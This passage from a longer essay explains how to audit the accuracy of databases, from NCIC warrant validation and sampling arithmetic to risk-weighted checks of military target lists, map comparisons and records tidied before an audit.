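Police use the opposite approach for NCIC, checking real entries at fixed intervals. The July 2026 operating manual of Utah's criminal justice information system (UCJIS, 2026) requires an agency to validate a warrant 60 to 90 days after entering it and every year after that. The validator must confirm that the entry is accurate, complete and still active. After the first round, this means contacting the court or another suitable source.

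Removing entries that nobody validates in time is a good default, because neglect then leads to a missing record instead of a false one. But police may then fail to arrest someone whose valid warrant was removed. The rules vary by type of record. States can arrange to have entries for stolen cars and guns validated only once, and records in the gang file follow a separate procedure.

Annual checks are too slow for warrants that courts can cancel at any time. If an entry becomes false at a random point in the year, it stays in the database for an average of six months before the next check. A Phoenix court had cancelled Isaac Evans's warrant 17 days before his arrest, so an annual check would probably not have caught the error in time.

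This makes the confirmation police must get before an arrest more important. If the warrant is the only reason for holding someone, the agency that entered it has 10 minutes to reply. If the agency still does not respond properly, the state official who oversees access to NCIC must cancel the record. But a quick reply can be based on the same error. If the Phoenix sheriff's office had checked only its own files, it would have confirmed Evans's warrant even though it had been cancelled.

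Comparing the databases directly would help. Agencies that send records electronically have to compare their own system with NCIC at least once a year, field by field, and investigate any entry that appears in one but not the other. If they filled in some fields from court or vehicle registration data, they must compare those sources too. This should expose copying errors and warrants that a court has cancelled, but not an address that was already wrong in the vehicle register.

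Simple automatic checks catch even less. eCFR's *Validation and data integrity of records in the system*, the federal rule for the gun background-check index, makes the FBI responsible for rejecting entries with detectably invalid data. Such a check rejects a birth date of 31 February but accepts a real address that belongs to someone else.

NCIC agencies must keep their written validation procedures, and evidence of their validation work, for FBI audits. An auditor can tell from these files whether staff followed the procedure, but would have to call a sample of courts to check whether the entries are accurate.

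### How many records to check

To measure what share of a database's records are false, an auditor has to draw records at random and check each one against what it describes. The methods discussed so far do not measure this share. The sample needed is often smaller than people expect.

If 1% of records are wrong, a randomly chosen record has a 99% chance of being correct. The chance that 299 of them are all correct is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. Checking 299 random records therefore gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The size of the database hardly matters, provided it is much larger than the sample.

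An auditor can use the same calculation to interpret a sample with no errors. If p is the true error rate, the chance of finding no errors in n records is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so an auditor who finds no errors can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/n.

| Records checked, none wrong | Upper limit on the error rate | False records that could remain in a database of one million |
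|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Finding no errors in a sample of 300 records is reassuring for a mailing list but not for a target database. It also doesn't show whether any particular record is right, so sampling can't replace checking each building before a strike.

When a sample does contain errors, the estimated error rate is still rough. Three errors in 299 records give an estimate of 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. The auditor may also miss errors. An auditor who misses one false record in five needs to check 373 records instead of 299 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

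The arithmetic also assumes that the auditor draws separate records. If 10,000 actions depend on 20 shared records, an auditor who samples 299 actions will check each record about 15 times and learn very little beyond what 20 checks would have revealed. In that case it is better to check all 20 records, starting with those that affect the most people.

### Why grave errors need a different sample

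Most records in a random sample can do little damage. In the illustrative list of 1,000 targets with seven-year-old labels, 131 labels were wrong, but only six or seven of the sites had become schools, clinics or housing. A random sample of 100 targets would find about 13 wrong labels, enough to show that the list has many errors. But if there were seven civilian sites, the sample would have a 48% chance of including none of them.

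In risk-weighted sampling, the auditor checks a record more often if it is more likely to be wrong or if an error in it would do more harm. Suppose 200 of the targets are buildings near homes and have imagery more than a year old, and this group includes six of the seven civilian sites. If the auditor uses 90 of the 100 checks on this group, each site in it has a 45% chance of being checked, and the chance of finding at least one of the six rises to about 97%.

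The other ten checks should go to the remaining 800 targets, because the auditor may be wrong about which targets are risky. The auditor then needs to reweight the results before quoting an error rate for the whole list. Each error found in the risky group stands for about 2.2 targets (200/90), while each error found in the rest stands for 80 (800/10). Without reweighting, an audit that correctly focused on the risky group would overstate the database's error rate.

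An auditor can also start with real places and look for them in the database, which can reveal omissions that checking existing entries cannot. People who count warehouse stock do this when they pick items off the shelves and look for them in the books. An auditor could take a list of schools in southern Iran and look up each location in the target database and the no-strike list. This directly checks the rare entries that matter most, but it requires a decent list of schools.

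### Comparing targets with public maps

A program could check every entry. The Decoder's account of the Los Angeles Times investigation mentions a proposal to compare targets automatically with services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person for review. The Pentagon has since announced a similar AI initiative.

Such a comparison might well have flagged the school in Minab, which public sources already showed. It would be less useful for a new clinic, a family living in a disused depot or a town the map covers poorly. The absence of an alert should therefore never count as evidence that a site is military.

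False alarms are a more manageable problem. Suppose the program flags five of the seven civilian sites on the list, along with 10% of the other 993 targets because a school or clinic stands nearby. Analysts then receive about 104 alerts, and only 5% are correct. At half an hour each, the alerts take 52 hours to review, compared with 500 hours for the full list. That review is worthwhile if the analysts have a week before the first strike. If they have only an afternoon, they may start to dismiss alerts as doctors do, and it would be better to begin with the flagged sites that have the oldest imagery.

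An enemy who knows that targets are checked against a public map could label a weapons store as a school on that map, so a match should lead to a closer look at the target rather than its automatic removal from the list.

How much the comparison adds depends on where the map gets its information. Suppose reviewers miss 40% of the wrong labels and the program, working alone, misses 30%. If their misses are independent, 12% of the wrong labels get past both. If their misses have the high level of dependence used in assessments of nuclear plants, 26% do (0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3)). Such dependence could arise if the map and the target database both took a building's description from the same old survey.

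### Cost, secrecy and records tidied for the auditor

Checking a sample of entries against reality costs far less than checking all of them. At the £2 per call assumed for the electricity company, ringing 299 households costs about £600, while ringing all 10,000 costs £20,000. The Leapfrog test needs registration, laboratory and nursing staff as well as a prescriber, but most hospitals finish it in under three hours. Interviews about cancelled orders take up busy clinicians' time, so Spector and colleagues do not contact anyone again within three months. Checking a military target costs much more because it may require new imagery and an experienced analyst, which is another reason to concentrate on the riskiest entries.

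Secrecy is a better objection to publishing records than to auditing them. Inspectors with security clearance can draw the sample, and a public summary can give its size, how they chose it and how many entries were wrong without identifying any site. An error rate might embarrass a military, but it would do little to help an enemy who does not know which entries are false. Access can still fail for ordinary reasons, as when GAO examined the planned successor to the military's target database in 2020 and pandemic restrictions prevented it from analysing classified cost and schedule data.

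Staff who know that an audit is coming can tidy the records first. The Leapfrog test guards against this in several ways. Each hospital receives a slightly different set of orders, and has three hours to enter the patients and another three to finish the test. Some orders are harmless, which makes it possible to detect a hospital that falsely claims a warning for every order. Leapfrog Group's *CPOE Evaluation Tool (V5.2) User Instructions* (2025) also requires hospitals to wait 120 days before retaking the test. Classen and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of hospitals a year fail on the time limit or the harmless orders.

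These defences are incomplete because the hospital records its own results, and someone there simply affirms that they are accurate. Hospitals can also improve the alerts they expect the test to cover and neglect others. An auditor checking a database can copy it before announcing the audit and draw the sample from the copy. The auditor can also check a log of changes and ask for an explanation of any burst of corrections in the week before a visit. If the corrections are right, they should stay, but the auditor should still count the original entries as errors.

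A database that is honestly kept and well documented can still contain false records. A landlord may give the electricity company the wrong flat number, and the clerk may enter it exactly, note the source and pass it to every system on the same day. An audit of provenance, age and links would find nothing wrong. The company should therefore also contact a random sample of the households it has cut off. Phone calls will reach some of those wrongly cut off. If nobody answers, someone has to visit, because the tenants may have left or the phone may have no power.
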